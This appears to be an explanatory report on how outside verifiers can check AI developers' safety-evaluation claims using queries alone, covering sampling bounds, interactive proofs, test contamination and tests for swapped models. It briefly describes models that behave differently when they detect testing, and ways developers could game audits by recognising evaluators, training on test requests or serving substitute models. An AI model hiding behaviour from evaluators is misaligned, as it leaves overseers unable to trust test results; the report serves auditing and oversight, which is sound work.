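# Checking AI safety-evaluation claims through queries alone, without the model's weights

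## What does a safety-evaluation claim say, and what can an outsider check?

A safety evaluation tests how an AI model behaves when people ask it for something dangerous or try to make it misbehave. Developers run these tests on their language models and publish the scores, which governments, customers and insurers use when deciding whether to trust a model. Often the developer has designed the test, run it and scored the results. Outsiders usually have to check those results without the model's weights, the billions of numbers produced by training that determine how the model answers.

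This report uses one example throughout. A developer collects a set of harmful requests, such as how to make a nerve agent or break into a hospital's network, and sends each one to its model. A judge, either a person or another model, labels each answer as harmful or harmless. The developer then reports that its model complied with at most 2% of the requests. A regulator, auditor, customer or another laboratory wants to check this claim. This outside party, the verifier, can only send prompts to the model and read the answers.

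Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, explain why AI developers' safety claims need outside checks. Companies that were "checking their own homework" have a poor record in other industries, and what AI developers publish rarely lets a reader reconstruct the conditions of a test or see whether somebody softened a bad finding. In their view, publishing more would not solve this, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They propose four levels of assurance. At the highest, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but they concede that nobody can yet carry out such an audit.

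### The four parts of the claim

The 2% figure combines four claims: the developer computed the score correctly, it tested the model it names, the verifier gets the same answers as everyone else, and the model behaves in use as it did in the test. Any one of these can be false while the other three are true.

Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, treat a rate like this one as an average of yes-or-no verdicts. The average depends on where the test requests come from, which model answers them and what rule turns an answer into a verdict. A developer that loosens the rule after reading the answers can turn 4% into 2% without changing the model. They therefore want the parties to fix the judging procedure before anyone selects the test requests. To check the score, a verifier needs either the full record of requests, answers and verdicts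 or a fresh sample that it can judge. Two honest parties may still reach different scores, because people often disagree about whether an answer is harmful.

The verifier also needs an identifier tied to one exact version of the model, and some reason to believe that the answers come from that version. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that the qualities that make a model sell can differ from those that make it score well in an audit, which gives a developer a motive to submit one version for testing and release another. The identifier can be an arbitrary code that reveals nothing about how the model works, but it must change whenever the model does. Couteau and colleagues insist that any update to the model, the source of requests or the judging rule creates a new claim, which needs a new certificate.

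Even if the verifier is querying the right version of the model, the developer might treat the verifier's prompts differently from other users' prompts. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in the cars used steering-wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to detect the official test, and let the emission controls underperform at all other times. An AI developer could do this more easily, because it runs the model on its own servers and usually knows who is testing and when. The verifier therefore needs either answers to queries that the developer cannot distinguish from ordinary traffic, or proof that the same system serves every user.

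Whether behaviour in the test carries over to real use is the hardest of the four to settle, because it concerns requests that nobody has sent yet. Settling it requires a test that resembles real use, and grounds for thinking that the model does not behave differently when someone is testing it. The mismatch between the test and real use is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of requests. Couteau and colleagues show that the failure rate in real use can differ from the rate in the test by at most this mismatch. If the mismatch is 3 percentage points, a true failure rate of 2% in the test could be 5% in use. Within a narrow topic, the rate can shift by more than the mismatch. If 5% of the test requests concern biological weapons, a mismatch of one percentage point that falls wholly within that topic can shift the compliance rate there by 20 points. Their protocols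 do not measure the mismatch, so somebody has to establish it independently.

A test's resemblance to real use does not help if the model can tell that it is being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that a model that suppresses some behaviour during evaluation leaves the same record as a model that never had it.

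### Kinds of access

How much of a safety-evaluation claim a verifier can check depends on what the verifier can see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) borrows the usual scale of access from software testing.

Query access, also called black-box access, lets a verifier send inputs and read outputs, and nothing more. The verifier can send 500 harmful requests, find that the model complied with nine of them, and report a compliance rate of 1.8%.

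Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, or its activations, the intermediate values the network computes while processing a prompt. Suppose the model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent. A verifier who can see the probabilities might find that the model had a 10% chance of opening its answer with "Sure", so about one in ten users who make the same request would see it begin to comply. A verifier with only query access would see the refusal and would have to repeat the request dozens of times to learn this.

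White-box access lets the verifier see the model's weights and computation. The verifier can then calculate how each small change to a prompt would alter the answer, and use this to search for a prompt that gets past the model's refusal. These prompts often look like gibberish, and Casper and colleagues think it highly unlikely that human guesswork or a search by queries would ever find them. The verifier can also retrain a copy of the model on a few harmful examples to see whether it still has dangerous knowledge that its refusals hide.

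Researchers disagree about where grey-box access ends and white-box access begins. Casper and colleagues count retraining as white-box access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, class retraining on the evaluator's own data as grey-box and reserve white-box for finer control over the training process. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box access", in which the auditor can run any analysis through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. They put access to documents, training data and internal test results in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. Readers therefore learn little from the term "grey-box access" in an audit report unless the report also lists the signals the auditor saw.

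Charnock and colleagues list several versions of query access. The developer may let the verifier see the model's chain of thought, the working notes that many models write before they answer, which can help distinguish a refusal from inability. The developer may also switch off the safety classifiers, separate filters that screen prompts and answers. It may also offer a "helpful-only" model, which was never trained to refuse.

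A reported compliance rate can depend heavily on which system was tested. If the bare model complies with 10% of harmful requests and a filter catches four out of five of the harmful answers, the product as sold complies with 2%. The developer can accurately report that 2%, but anyone who gets around the filter reaches a model that complies with 10%. A verifier who can query only the finished product cannot separate the filter's contribution from the model's, so before checking the 2%, the verifier has to ask which system it describes.

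### Is query access enough?

Casper and colleagues argued that queries alone are not enough to check a safety claim, and their paper opened a debate that is still going on. A language model accepts too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors rely on intuition to choose which ones to try. Auditors who work this way have proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to bypass its safeguards) and backdoors (planted behaviour that a particular trigger in the prompt switches on). A developer that knows the test can patch the model's answers to those prompts without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain itself is little help, because its explanations tend not to match how it reached the answer. Their most general point is that a finite number of queries can guarantee nothing about a system without further assumptions, so queries can find failures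 but cannot rule them out.

Those further assumptions determine what the answers can establish. If the verifier draws requests at random from a fixed pool, and the model stays the same throughout, a few hundred answers put an upper bound on the failure rate across that pool, which is what the 2% claim is about. They do not bound how badly the model responds to the worst request in the pool. The objection is therefore much stronger against "this model will never explain how to make a nerve agent" than against "this model complied with at most 2% of these requests".

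*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a reply published later the same year, defends query access as the minimum for an informative audit. It argues that query access carries less risk than deeper access, works with any model design, and suits AI systems well because an auditor can query them repeatedly. The paper goes too far in also claiming that the results of such an audit are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. The guarantee holds only if the auditor is querying the released model and gets the same answers as everyone else, and query access alone does not establish either.

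More recent work has tested the claim of Casper and colleagues by experiment as well as by argument. Charnock and colleagues cite studies from 2025 in which attacks on a model's internals exposed capabilities that prompting had missed. Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioural evidence is enough to show that a model has some capability, or to bound its bias or robustness, but not to show that it has no hidden objective or does not deceive. Theirs is a position paper, so this division is a judgement rather than a measurement. It fits the 2% example, since queries can check the measured rate but not whether that rate is a sign of good character. They also caution those who would simply demand the weights that methods for reading a model's internals are not yet mature enough to close the gap on their own.

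### What each side keeps secret

Developers have good reasons to refuse to share a model's weights. Bucknall and colleagues (2025) put the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars, and anyone who copied the weights would get the model without paying that cost. A thief could also misuse the model. Casper and colleagues report that retraining on a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's safety training almost entirely, and governments have begun to treat the security of weights as a matter of national security. Even modest grey-box access can leak trade secrets, because an evaluator who sees the word probabilities can infer details of the model's size and architecture.

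Evaluators also need to keep their tests secret, though this gets less attention. If the developer obtains the test requests, it can train the model to refuse exactly those requests, which improves the score without making the model safer on anything else. Some tests also contain hazardous material, for instance on cyberattacks. Evaluators normally send their tests through the developer's servers, where the developer could log every prompt. Some developers promise certain customers that they will retain no data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an outsider could verify this. Because of this risk, the makers of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, ran OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of puzzles and withheld their fully private set.

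Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem, in which each party needs something that the other has good reason to hide. They criticize most proposed solutions for protecting only the developer. Casper and colleagues, for example, suggest special interfaces and secure rooms on the developer's premises, which protect the weights but not the test.

One objection is that evaluators do worse work when they keep their methods secret from the developer. After an early outside audit of one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour had it known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues agree but argue that giving evaluators fuller access and information would bring most of the same benefit while preserving their independence. That seems right for a verifier that suspects the developer of lying, because it can't reasonably share its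 test plan with the developer beforehand.

Couteau and colleagues describe a partial solution to the evaluator's half of the problem. The developer first fixes the model, and a public lottery draw then determines which requests a generator produces for the test. The developer cannot have trained on these requests because they did not yet exist, and the test can be public from then on. But the developer could still have trained on similar output from the same generator, in which case the 2% would be accurate for the test but a poor guide to how the model handles other requests.

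### Convincing someone without showing them

Cryptographers have long studied the developer's half of the problem, which is how to convince a suspicious party without handing over the secret. Later parts of this subject borrow their vocabulary. The prover makes a claim and may be lying, and the verifier checks the claim. In the example, the prover is the developer.

A prover with normal sight tells a colour-blind verifier that two balls, which look identical to the verifier, differ in colour. The verifier takes the balls behind his back, swaps them or leaves them as they are, brings them out again and asks the prover whether he swapped them. They repeat this twenty times.

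If the balls differ in colour, an honest prover gets every answer right and convinces the verifier. Completeness means that an honest prover with a true claim passes with high probability. If the balls have the same colour, the prover can only guess, and her chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million. Soundness means that a false claim fails with high probability, whatever the prover tries. A good check needs both, since a regulator could achieve perfect completeness with no soundness by approving every safety report, or the reverse by rejecting every one.

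The colour-blind verifier also never learns which ball is red. He knew each correct answer before he heard it, so he could have written out the whole conversation himself. Cryptographers formalise this idea with an algorithm called a simulator. A proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing from it except that the claim is true. A zero-knowledge proof of the developer's claim would convince the verifier that the model complied with at most 2% of the requests, without revealing anything else about the weights.

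The last term, commitment, means publishing a short value computed from a model's weights. It works like a sealed bid at an auction, which nobody else can read and the bidder can no longer change. Outsiders cannot recover the weights from the value, and the developer cannot later pass off different weights as the ones it committed to. The commitment settles which model the 2% claim is about, but it does not by itself show that this model is answering the verifier's prompts.

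## How many queries does it take to confirm a reported failure rate?

A verifier can estimate a model's failure rate by drawing requests at random and judging the model's answers, much as a pollster estimates public opinion from a sample. The number of queries needed depends on how precise the estimate has to be and how much risk of error the verifier will accept. The query counts in this section assume that the verifier is querying the right model and gets the same answers as everyone else.

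### A verifier working alone

Suppose the verifier draws n requests independently from the pool that the claim is about, sends each one to the model once, and works out the share of harmful answers. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how far this share can stray from the true rate. The chance that the two differ by more than t is at most 2·exp(−2nt²). If the verifier will accept a failure probability of η, it can set this expression equal to η and solve for n:

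n = ln(2/η) / (2t²)

To estimate the rate to within one percentage point (t = 0.01) with a 5% risk of error (η = 0.05), the verifier needs 18,445 queries. Estimating it to within three points takes 2,050. Halving the margin of error quadruples the number of queries, while cutting the risk from 5% to 1% adds only 44%. The size of the pool does not appear in the formula, so a pool of a billion requests takes no more queries than a pool of a hundred thousand.

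Hoeffding's formula holds for every failure rate, so it has to allow for a rate of 50%, where random samples vary most. Samples vary much less when the rate is near zero. A model with failure rate p answers n random requests without failing with probability (1 − p)^n, which drops below 5% once n reaches about 3/p. Zero failures in n trials therefore show with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n, a result called the rule of three. At that confidence level, 149 harmless answers with no failures show that the rate is below 2%. Showing that it is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000, and the sample could still miss a failure that depends on a rare trigger.

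Requiring zero failures would be an unfair test of the developer's claim, though. A model that complies with exactly 2% of harmful requests meets the claim, but would fail the 149-request test 95% of the time. The verifier therefore has to allow some failures. It also needs a tolerance gap, g, between the highest rate it must accept and the lowest rate it must reject, because no realistic number of queries can separate 2% from 2.0001%. In the running example, the verifier must accept a true rate of 2% or less and reject a true rate of 5% or more, so g = 0.03. If the true rate lies between the two, either verdict is allowed.

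To distinguish a true rate of 2% from one of 5%, a verifier working alone needs about 385 queries if the risks of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting the claim are each to be 5%. It accepts the claim if the model complied at most 12 times. A model with a true rate of 2% would comply about eight times on average, and one with a true rate of 5% about 19 times. The verifier that found nine failures in 500 queries, a rate of 1.8%, can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3.1%, which is enough to rule out 5% but not to establish 2%.

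Detecting the same three-point gap takes far more queries at higher failure rates. Separating 40% from 43% takes about 2,900 queries, because the variance of a single yes-or-no verdict at failure rate p is p(1 − p), which is 0.24 at 40% and only 0.02 at 2%.

### Letting the developer do most of the work

Each query requires someone to run the model and someone, who may be a paid expert, to judge the answer. Couteau and colleagues argue that the developer should bear most of this cost, since it has more resources than any auditor and gains most from a good result. Their method is an interactive proof of proximity, in which a verifier with limited resources questions a powerful prover it does not trust and becomes convinced only that the claim is approximately true.

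The simplest version is a spot check:

1. The two sides fix the model, the source of requests and the judging rule.
2. The verifier draws a large random set of requests and sends it to the developer.
3. The developer runs the model on every request, judges every answer and returns the full list of verdicts.
4. The verifier works out the failure rate from the list and rejects the claim if the rate is too high.
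5. The verifier picks a few of the requests at random, runs and judges them itself, and rejects the claim if any verdict differs from the developer's.

The developer has to hand over all its verdicts before it learns which ones the verifier will recheck. To hide a high failure rate, it must falsify many of them, so a random recheck will probably include a falsified one.

In the running example, the verifier can split the gap of 0.03 into three parts of 0.01. It draws 18,445 requests, enough to bring the failure rate in the sample within one percentage point of the true rate. An honest developer whose model complies with 2% of all requests will find at most 3% in the sample, so the verifier sets the limit at 3%. If the true rate is 5%, the sample will contain at least 4%, and the developer can meet the limit only by recording at least 1% of the sample, about 185 harmful answers, as harmless.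 Each recheck then has at least a 1% chance of finding a false verdict, so the chance that 299 rechecks all miss is at most 0.99^299, just under 5%.

The developer therefore evaluates about 18,400 answers, and the verifier rechecks 299 of them. To tell a 40% failure rate from 43%, the verifier would need about 2,900 evaluations alone, so the spot check would reduce its work to about a tenth. To tell 2% from 5%, it needs only 385 alone, so the developer's 18,400 evaluations reduce its work by just 86. The spot check can also carry a higher risk of accepting a false claim than the direct test, whose risk is 5%. The sample may be unrepresentative (a risk of up to 2.5% in this direction), or the rechecks may miss the false verdicts (up to 5%). To bring the total risk down to 5%, the verifier has to make 368 rechecks, which is 17 fewer than the evaluations it needs alone.

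The verifier can recheck fewer answers if the developer judges more. If the developer judges about 73,800, the sampling error falls to half a percentage point, a lying developer has to falsify 2% of the sample, and 149 rechecks catch the lie with 95% probability. The verifier still needs at least 99 rechecks however large the sample is, because the developer never has to falsify more than the full gap of three points. At these low rates, the developer's help cuts the verifier's work at most about fourfold, compared with thirtyfold for 40% and 43%. If the developer claims that its model never complied, its help doesn't reduce the verifier's work, because a verifier working alone can separate 0% from 3% with 99 queries.

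### What no protocol can avoid

In the protocol by Couteau and colleagues, the number of evaluations the verifier runs grows in proportion to 1/g as the gap g shrinks, and the number the developer runs grows in proportion to 1/g². Halving the gap therefore doubles the verifier's work and quadruples the developer's. In an earlier protocol by Amir, Goldreich and Rothblum, the developer's work grew in proportion to 1/g³.

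They also prove that no protocol can improve on these growth rates in general. Suppose a developer with a bad model sends exactly the messages that an honest developer with a good model would have sent. The verifier can notice only by querying a request on which the two models differ. If such requests make up a share of the pool not much larger than g, finding one takes on the order of 1/g queries. The developer can't get by with fewer queries either, because a lone verifier could make both sides' queries itself. The two sides together must therefore make at least as many queries as a lone verifier needs, which is on the order of 1/g².

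The number of requests the verifier must collect is separate from the number of answers it must judge. If the requests come from real users, the verifier has to collect on the order of 1/g² of them itself. No amount of interaction reduces this number, because a dishonest developer could behave exactly as if the users were a different, better-behaved population, and only the verifier's own sample could show otherwise. In the spot check, the verifier judges 299 answers but has to collect all 18,445 requests.

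Couteau and colleagues prove this sampling bound only for failure rates that stay away from 0 and 1, but most safety claims concern rates near zero. For a gap of 0.03 and a 5% risk of error, their formula shows that the verifier needs at least 108 samples when the rates lie between 40% and 60%. When the rates can be as low as 2%, the guaranteed minimum falls to nine. Known tests use far more samples than either minimum, but rates near zero do take fewer samples to check. The zero-failure test, which they give as an exception to the 1/g² rule, needs a number of samples that grows only as 1/g. A lone verifier therefore already needs relatively few samples for most safety claims, and the theory has the least to add there. It saves more samples for claims about accuracy or usefulness, where the rates are often nearer 50%.

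The test may also reject an honest developer's claim. Unless the claimed rate is close to 0 or 1, a protocol that never rejects true claims would require the two sides to evaluate a fixed share of the pool, however large it is. A regulator might therefore want to allow retakes, but these help dishonest developers too. A false claim with a 7.5% chance of passing once has a 21% chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

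The recheck also depends on the model giving the same answer to the same request every time. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a request that the model refused for the developer may succeed for the verifier. Suppose the model has a 2% chance of complying with any given request, independently each time. An honest developer's verdicts would then differ from the verifier's in about 12 of the 299 rechecks, and the verifier would reject a true claim. Couteau and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the verdict as a fixed function of the request. In practice, the developer and the verifier would also have to fix the random numbers the model uses. A verifier working alone doesn't have this problem because it never compares two runs.

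### One test set for many auditors

Instead of collecting thousands of real requests, a verifier can use a generator, a program that turns a random string, called a seed, into a test request. The same seed always produces the same request. The claim is then about an average over a known list of seeds, so the verifier doesn't have to find out what the population of requests looks like. Couteau and colleagues show that the verifier needs to run the generator only O(1/g) times. The verifier sends the developer a short rule for choosing the seeds and generates only the few hundred requests that it rechecks.

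If the seeds come from a public lottery draw, many auditors can share one run by the developer. The developer evaluates its model once on the resulting requests, and each auditor makes its own rechecks. The same requests can also serve several criteria if the parties fix the criteria before the draw. The number of requests needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of criteria, so ten criteria need about 30,000 requests in the running example, compared with 18,445 for one. Someone must still judge each answer on each criterion. Couteau and colleagues favour a lottery because anyone able to steer the result would have a more profitable use for that ability than passing an audit.

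The public draw must not determine which verdicts the auditors recheck. If the developer could predict the rechecks, it could falsify only the other verdicts, so each auditor has to choose its rechecks at random and keep them secret until the developer has committed to its answers. Because the auditors share a test set, an unrepresentative draw would mislead all of them, and agreement among a hundred auditors is no evidence that the set is representative.

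All of this establishes the failure rate only on generated requests, so somebody still has to measure the mismatch with real use. That may take a large sample of real requests, which the generator was meant to make unnecessary. Generated data also tend to represent rare kinds of input poorly. This is a particular concern for safety tests, because the requests that get past a model's refusals are often unusual.

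Auditors could instead share a set of real requests, but only if they all trust whoever collected it. Couteau and colleagues consider that trust much less reasonable to assume than trust in a lottery.

### When the two sides judge differently

The spot check rejects a claim as soon as one verdict differs, so it works only if both sides judge answers identically. It cannot distinguish honest disagreement from lying about the same share of answers. If two honest judges disagree on 1% of answers, 299 rechecks would produce about three mismatches, and the verifier would reject an honest developer 95% of the time.

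Couteau and colleagues therefore give a protocol that tolerates some mismatches. The developer first reports only the total number of failures in the sample. It then splits the sample in half and reports a count for each half. The verifier checks that the counts add up and picks a half, and they repeat the process on that half until one request remains, which the verifier judges itself. A developer that understated the total must also understate the count for at least one half at each split. If it reports 30 failures in 1,000 requests where the verifier's judge would find 40, each descent from the full sample to a single request has at least a 1% chance of ending in a mismatch. The verifier repeats the descent many times and rejects the claim if the mismatch rate exceeds half the tolerance gap.

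κ is the average difference between the two judges, which for yes-or-no verdicts is at most the share of answers on which they disagree. The protocol works only if g > 2κ. A model that complies with 2% of requests according to the developer's judge may comply with as many as 2% + κ according to the verifier's, and a model that complies with 5% may appear to comply with as few as 5% − κ. The first figure stays below the second only if κ is below 1.5 percentage points. Two judges who agree on 98% of answers could fail this condition, because their κ could be as high as 2 points.

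The number of evaluations rises steeply before that limit. If κ is one percentage point, only one point of the three-point gap is left, and both sides need about nine times as many evaluations. With the constants in Couteau and colleagues' proof, the verifier would have to make about 39,500. A verifier working alone with its own judge would need about 3,600 to separate 3% from 4%. The proof's constants are loose, and a sharper analysis would reduce the 39,500, but at low failure rates the verifier may do better to skip the protocol.

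The protocol also assumes a known bound on κ, so the two sides would have to measure their disagreement beforehand. A value below 1.5% might be achievable for a model that refuses nearly everything, because most of its answers will be plain refusals on which any two judges agree. Alternatively, both sides could use the same published model as judge, which would bring κ to zero, but the certificate would then be about that judge's verdicts, including its mistakes.

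### Tests the model may have seen

These guarantees all assume that the developer froze the model before anyone drew the test requests. Couteau and colleagues prove that their protocols hold even against a developer with unlimited computing power that knows every detail of the model and the requests, but the protocols do not hold if the developer changes the model during the audit. A developer that could retrain the model on the 18,445 requests it receives in the spot check could return truthful verdicts and pass every recheck, while the model still complied with 5% of other requests.

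A model may have trained on an existing benchmark before the audit begins, even if nobody intended it, because developers train large models on much of the internet, where test questions and their sources often appear. Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, asks when an evaluator can still trust the score. In his basic setting, the evaluator sees the model's answers only on a random sample of test questions, which the developer may also have had, and the developer may have built the model in any way.

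An evaluator can estimate the true score only if a small number of inputs account for nearly all of real use. Suppose two models answer every test question correctly, but one is also right about everything else and the other is wrong about everything else. They produce the same test results, so no scoring method can tell them apart, yet their true failure rates differ by the share of real use that the test leaves out. This holds even if the evaluator knows every correct answer and exactly how often each input occurs.

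If a few inputs account for most real use, training the model on them is harmless. Talwar gives the example of a transit agency's chatbot, which has to answer "How much is a monthly pass?" correctly whether or not the question was in its training data. In a collection of 4.2 billion words from Reddit, 1,000 distinct words make up nearly three quarters of the total and 100,000 make up nearly 99%, so an evaluator could test a system that reads English aloud on a manageable list of words. Talwar's evaluation method counts every untested input as a failure. A refinement estimates from the sample how concentrated real use is. Its upper bound on the failure rate therefore remains valid if use is more varied than expected, but the bound may then be too loose to be useful.

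Even in favourable cases, the number of samples needed grows with the number of common inputs as well as with the precision, so a population dominated by 1,000 inputs can require on the order of a thousand times as many samples as a fresh test would. This approach also seems poorly suited to harmful requests, because people can phrase them in endless ways. Grouping similar requests helps only if the model treats the whole group alike, and jailbreaks prevent that. An old public benchmark therefore supports the developer's 2% claim only if the verifier has some other reason to believe the model did not train on it.

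With fresh test questions, the ordinary sample sizes apply again. Talwar also considers evaluators that can get fresh questions but not the correct answers to them. For some mathematical functions, an evaluator can work out the correct answer at one point from the model's answers at other points, and so needs few known answers. Nobody has shown that harmlessness has this kind of structure, but a safety test rarely needs it, because a judge can usually recognise a harmful answer without a correct one to compare it with. Fresh requests and a competent judge are therefore enough to check the 2% claim.

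Talwar separates this problem from ranking models. Studies of image classifiers found that models scored noticeably lower on fresh test images than on the old benchmark, but their order stayed largely the same. A contaminated test may therefore still help a customer choose between two models, but a regulator checking whether a rate is below 2% needs the absolute figure, which contamination distorts.

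### Proofs about learning

Computer scientists have developed several other ways for a weak verifier to check a powerful learner's work. These methods resemble the spot check but establish different things.

Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff introduced PAC verification, named after "probably approximately correct" learning, in 2021. It checks whether a learned model is nearly as good as the best model in some class. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) constructs such proofs for several classes of simple yes-or-no functions. For functions that depend on only k of their n inputs, the number of examples the verifier needs depends on k and not on n. In the running example, such a proof would address whether the developer could have trained a model that complied less often. It would not settle the developer's claim, because the reported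 2% could be accurate for a model far worse than the best available, or false for one that is nearly the best. PAC verification also requires a precisely defined class of competing models, which nobody has for the behaviour of large language models.

*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) considers a verifier that must choose the better of two models with help from two competing provers, at least one of which is honest. Its motivating case is a pair of models that predict how proteins interact, where checking a single prediction can take an expensive laboratory experiment. The verifier sends both provers the same questions. If they give the same answer, it must be right, because one of them is honest. If they ever disagree, the verifier checks one disputed answer itself, learns which prover lied, and relies on the other from then on, so it needs only one check however many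 questions it asks.

Canetti and colleagues extend this idea to models whose error rates are both tiny and nearly equal. For the simplest measure of error, and with every input equally likely, the verifier picks a model whose error rate is at most (1 + ε) times that of the better one, for any ε above zero. If ε = 0.1 and the better model errs 2% of the time, the chosen model errs at most 2.2% of the time. In the worst case, this precision requires the provers to do work that grows exponentially with input length.

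A regulator could apply the basic idea to the 2% claim by having a rival laboratory judge the same 18,445 answers as the developer, then checking one answer on which they differ. This would take the regulator far less work than 299 rechecks, but it relies on the rival having full query access to the model and not colluding with the developer. It also requires disputes that can be settled clearly, because if the two laboratories honestly disagree about whether an answer is harmful, settling one case does not show that either lied about the rest.

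Apart from the shared test set, the proofs described so far require the developer to respond to each verifier separately. Ngo and Kim (2026) remove this requirement in *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms*. A learner publishes its result once with a certificate, and any user can then check the result against their own data without contacting the learner. If the check succeeds, the result is very likely valid for that user's data, even if the learner used data from a different population.

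The certificates cover algorithms that learn from a series of averages over the data, where the choice of each average may depend on earlier results. A learner that uses k such averages needs a number of samples that grows roughly as √k, because choosing later averages using the same data risks overfitting. The certificate lists the results, which determine the averages chosen, so a user can check them all in one batch on fresh data, using a sample that grows only as log k. For a million averages, √k is 1,000 and the natural logarithm of k is about 14.

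Ngo and Kim's method reduces the data a user needs, but not the computation, because checking a certificate means retracing the learner's calculation step by step. For a large language model, that would be comparable to repeating the training run. The learner must also publish its result, which for a language model would be the weights.

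## Is the model that answers the verifier the one the claim is about?

The sample sizes above hold only if the verifier's queries reach the model named in the claim and get the same answers anyone else would get. A developer could instead run a different model under the same name, or recognise the verifier and send it special answers. Statistical tests often catch a swapped model if the verifier has a trusted copy of the named model for comparison, but they are much less effective against a developer that can tell who is asking.

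### Testing for a swapped model

Most research on swapped models deals with a commercial problem. Many companies sell access to openly released models made by others, and they can cut costs by secretly running a cheaper model than the one the customer is paying for. The substitute could be a smaller or older model, one from another family, a fine-tuned version (one with extra training), or a quantised copy, which stores the weights with fewer digits so that it runs on less hardware. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, warn that fine-tuning and quantisation can also affect a model's safety. If the claimed model complies with 2% of harmful requests and the substitute with 32%, sending one request in ten to the substitute raises the overall rate to 5%.

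Cai and colleagues treat the problem as a hypothesis test. Let P_claimed(y|x) be the probability that the claimed model gives answer y to prompt x, and P_served(y|x) the probability that the service does. The null hypothesis is that the two are equal for every prompt the verifier might draw:

H₀: P_served(y|x) = P_claimed(y|x)

The verifier collects answers from the service and rejects H₀ if those answers would be very unlikely were H₀ true. The test's false-alarm rate is the chance that it flags an honest service, and its power is the chance that it flags a dishonest one.

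Simpler checks are unreliable. A verifier might set the service to always choose the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word) and check whether the answers are identical to those from its own copy of the model. When Cai and colleagues tried this with two small models and 100 prompts, the answers never matched exactly, probably because different hardware and software round calculations differently. Asking the model to name itself doesn't help much either. It may give its family name, but it rarely gives its size or precision correctly, and a hidden instruction can make it claim to be a different model.

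Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed a more systematic method, model equality testing, in 2024. The verifier collects one pile of answers from the service and another from its reference copy, using the same prompts, and computes a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are answers from the service, y and y′ are answers from the reference copy, and k counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. If both sets of answers come from the same model, answers from different sets resemble each other as much as answers from the same set, and the expression is zero. To find out how large a value chance alone could produce, the verifier pools the answers, splits them at random into two new sets and recomputes the value, perhaps a thousand times. It flags the service if the original value exceeds 95% of the recomputed ones.

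Cai and colleagues found that this test mostly misses quantised copies. With smaller models, it detected the copy less than 20% of the time, and often only about 5% of the time, which is also how often it flags honest services. It did better with larger models, but fell to chance when the service used the quantised copy for only 20% of its answers. Programs trained to recognise a model's style could tell different models apart about 98% of the time in earlier work, but they were right only about half the time when Cai and colleagues used them to separate four models from their quantised copies. Benchmark scores also barely differed. One large model answered 78.2% of questions correctly on a standard knowledge test, and its quantised copy answered 77.8%.

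A verifier checking the 2% claim may not mind a copy this close to the original. But these tests compare answers to ordinary prompts, and a copy that matches the original on those could still respond differently to harmful requests. The verifier should include some harmful requests among its test prompts.

A model's word probabilities reveal much more than its text does, and Cai and colleagues consider them sensitive enough to expose quantisation. But they are a form of grey-box access that a service can stop providing, and they vary slightly between machines even when the model is the same.

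### Using ordinary prompts

Model equality testing has a further weakness, which is that it works best with unusual prompts sent many times. A dishonest company could recognise these and answer them with the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test that uses ordinary prompts and sends each one only once:

1. The verifier sends a prompt to the service and keeps the answer.
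2. It generates many answers to the same prompt, say 100, with its reference copy.
3. It scores every answer by how far down the reference model's list of likely next tokens each chosen token stood.
4. It works out what share of the reference answers scored lower than the service's answer.

If the service runs the claimed model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere among the 100, so over many prompts the shares will spread evenly between 0 and 1. A different model tends to produce tokens to which the reference model assigns low probability, which bunches the shares towards 1. The verifier measures the departure from an even spread with the standard Cramér–von Mises test and rejects H₀ if a departure that large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time.

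Zhu and colleagues report that, with the same number of queries, their test had higher power than model equality testing in every setting they tried. The settings included fine-tuned models and a hidden instruction that made a model less likely to refuse. Such changes are directly relevant to the 2% claim, and a company could make them without replacing the model.

### Telling a substitute from an unusual setting

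Both tests assume that the service runs the model with the same settings as the verifier, but honest companies often use different ones. They choose their own temperature (how randomly the model picks its words), discourage repetition to different degrees, and add standing instructions, usually without documenting these choices. A test that compares their answers with those from a single reference setting may flag them as frauds.

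Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, start from the observation that an unusual setting shifts all the answers together, while an occasional substitute produces a few answers that stand out from the rest. Their test takes each answer from the service and measures how surprising it is to the claimed model:

z(T) = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

The sums run over the tokens in the answer. For each token, sₜ is its surprisal (the negative logarithm of the probability the claimed model gives it at temperature T), Hₜ is the expected surprisal at that point under the same model and temperature, and σₜ² is the variance of that surprisal. An answer that the claimed model wrote at temperature T should score around zero, with a standard deviation of about one.

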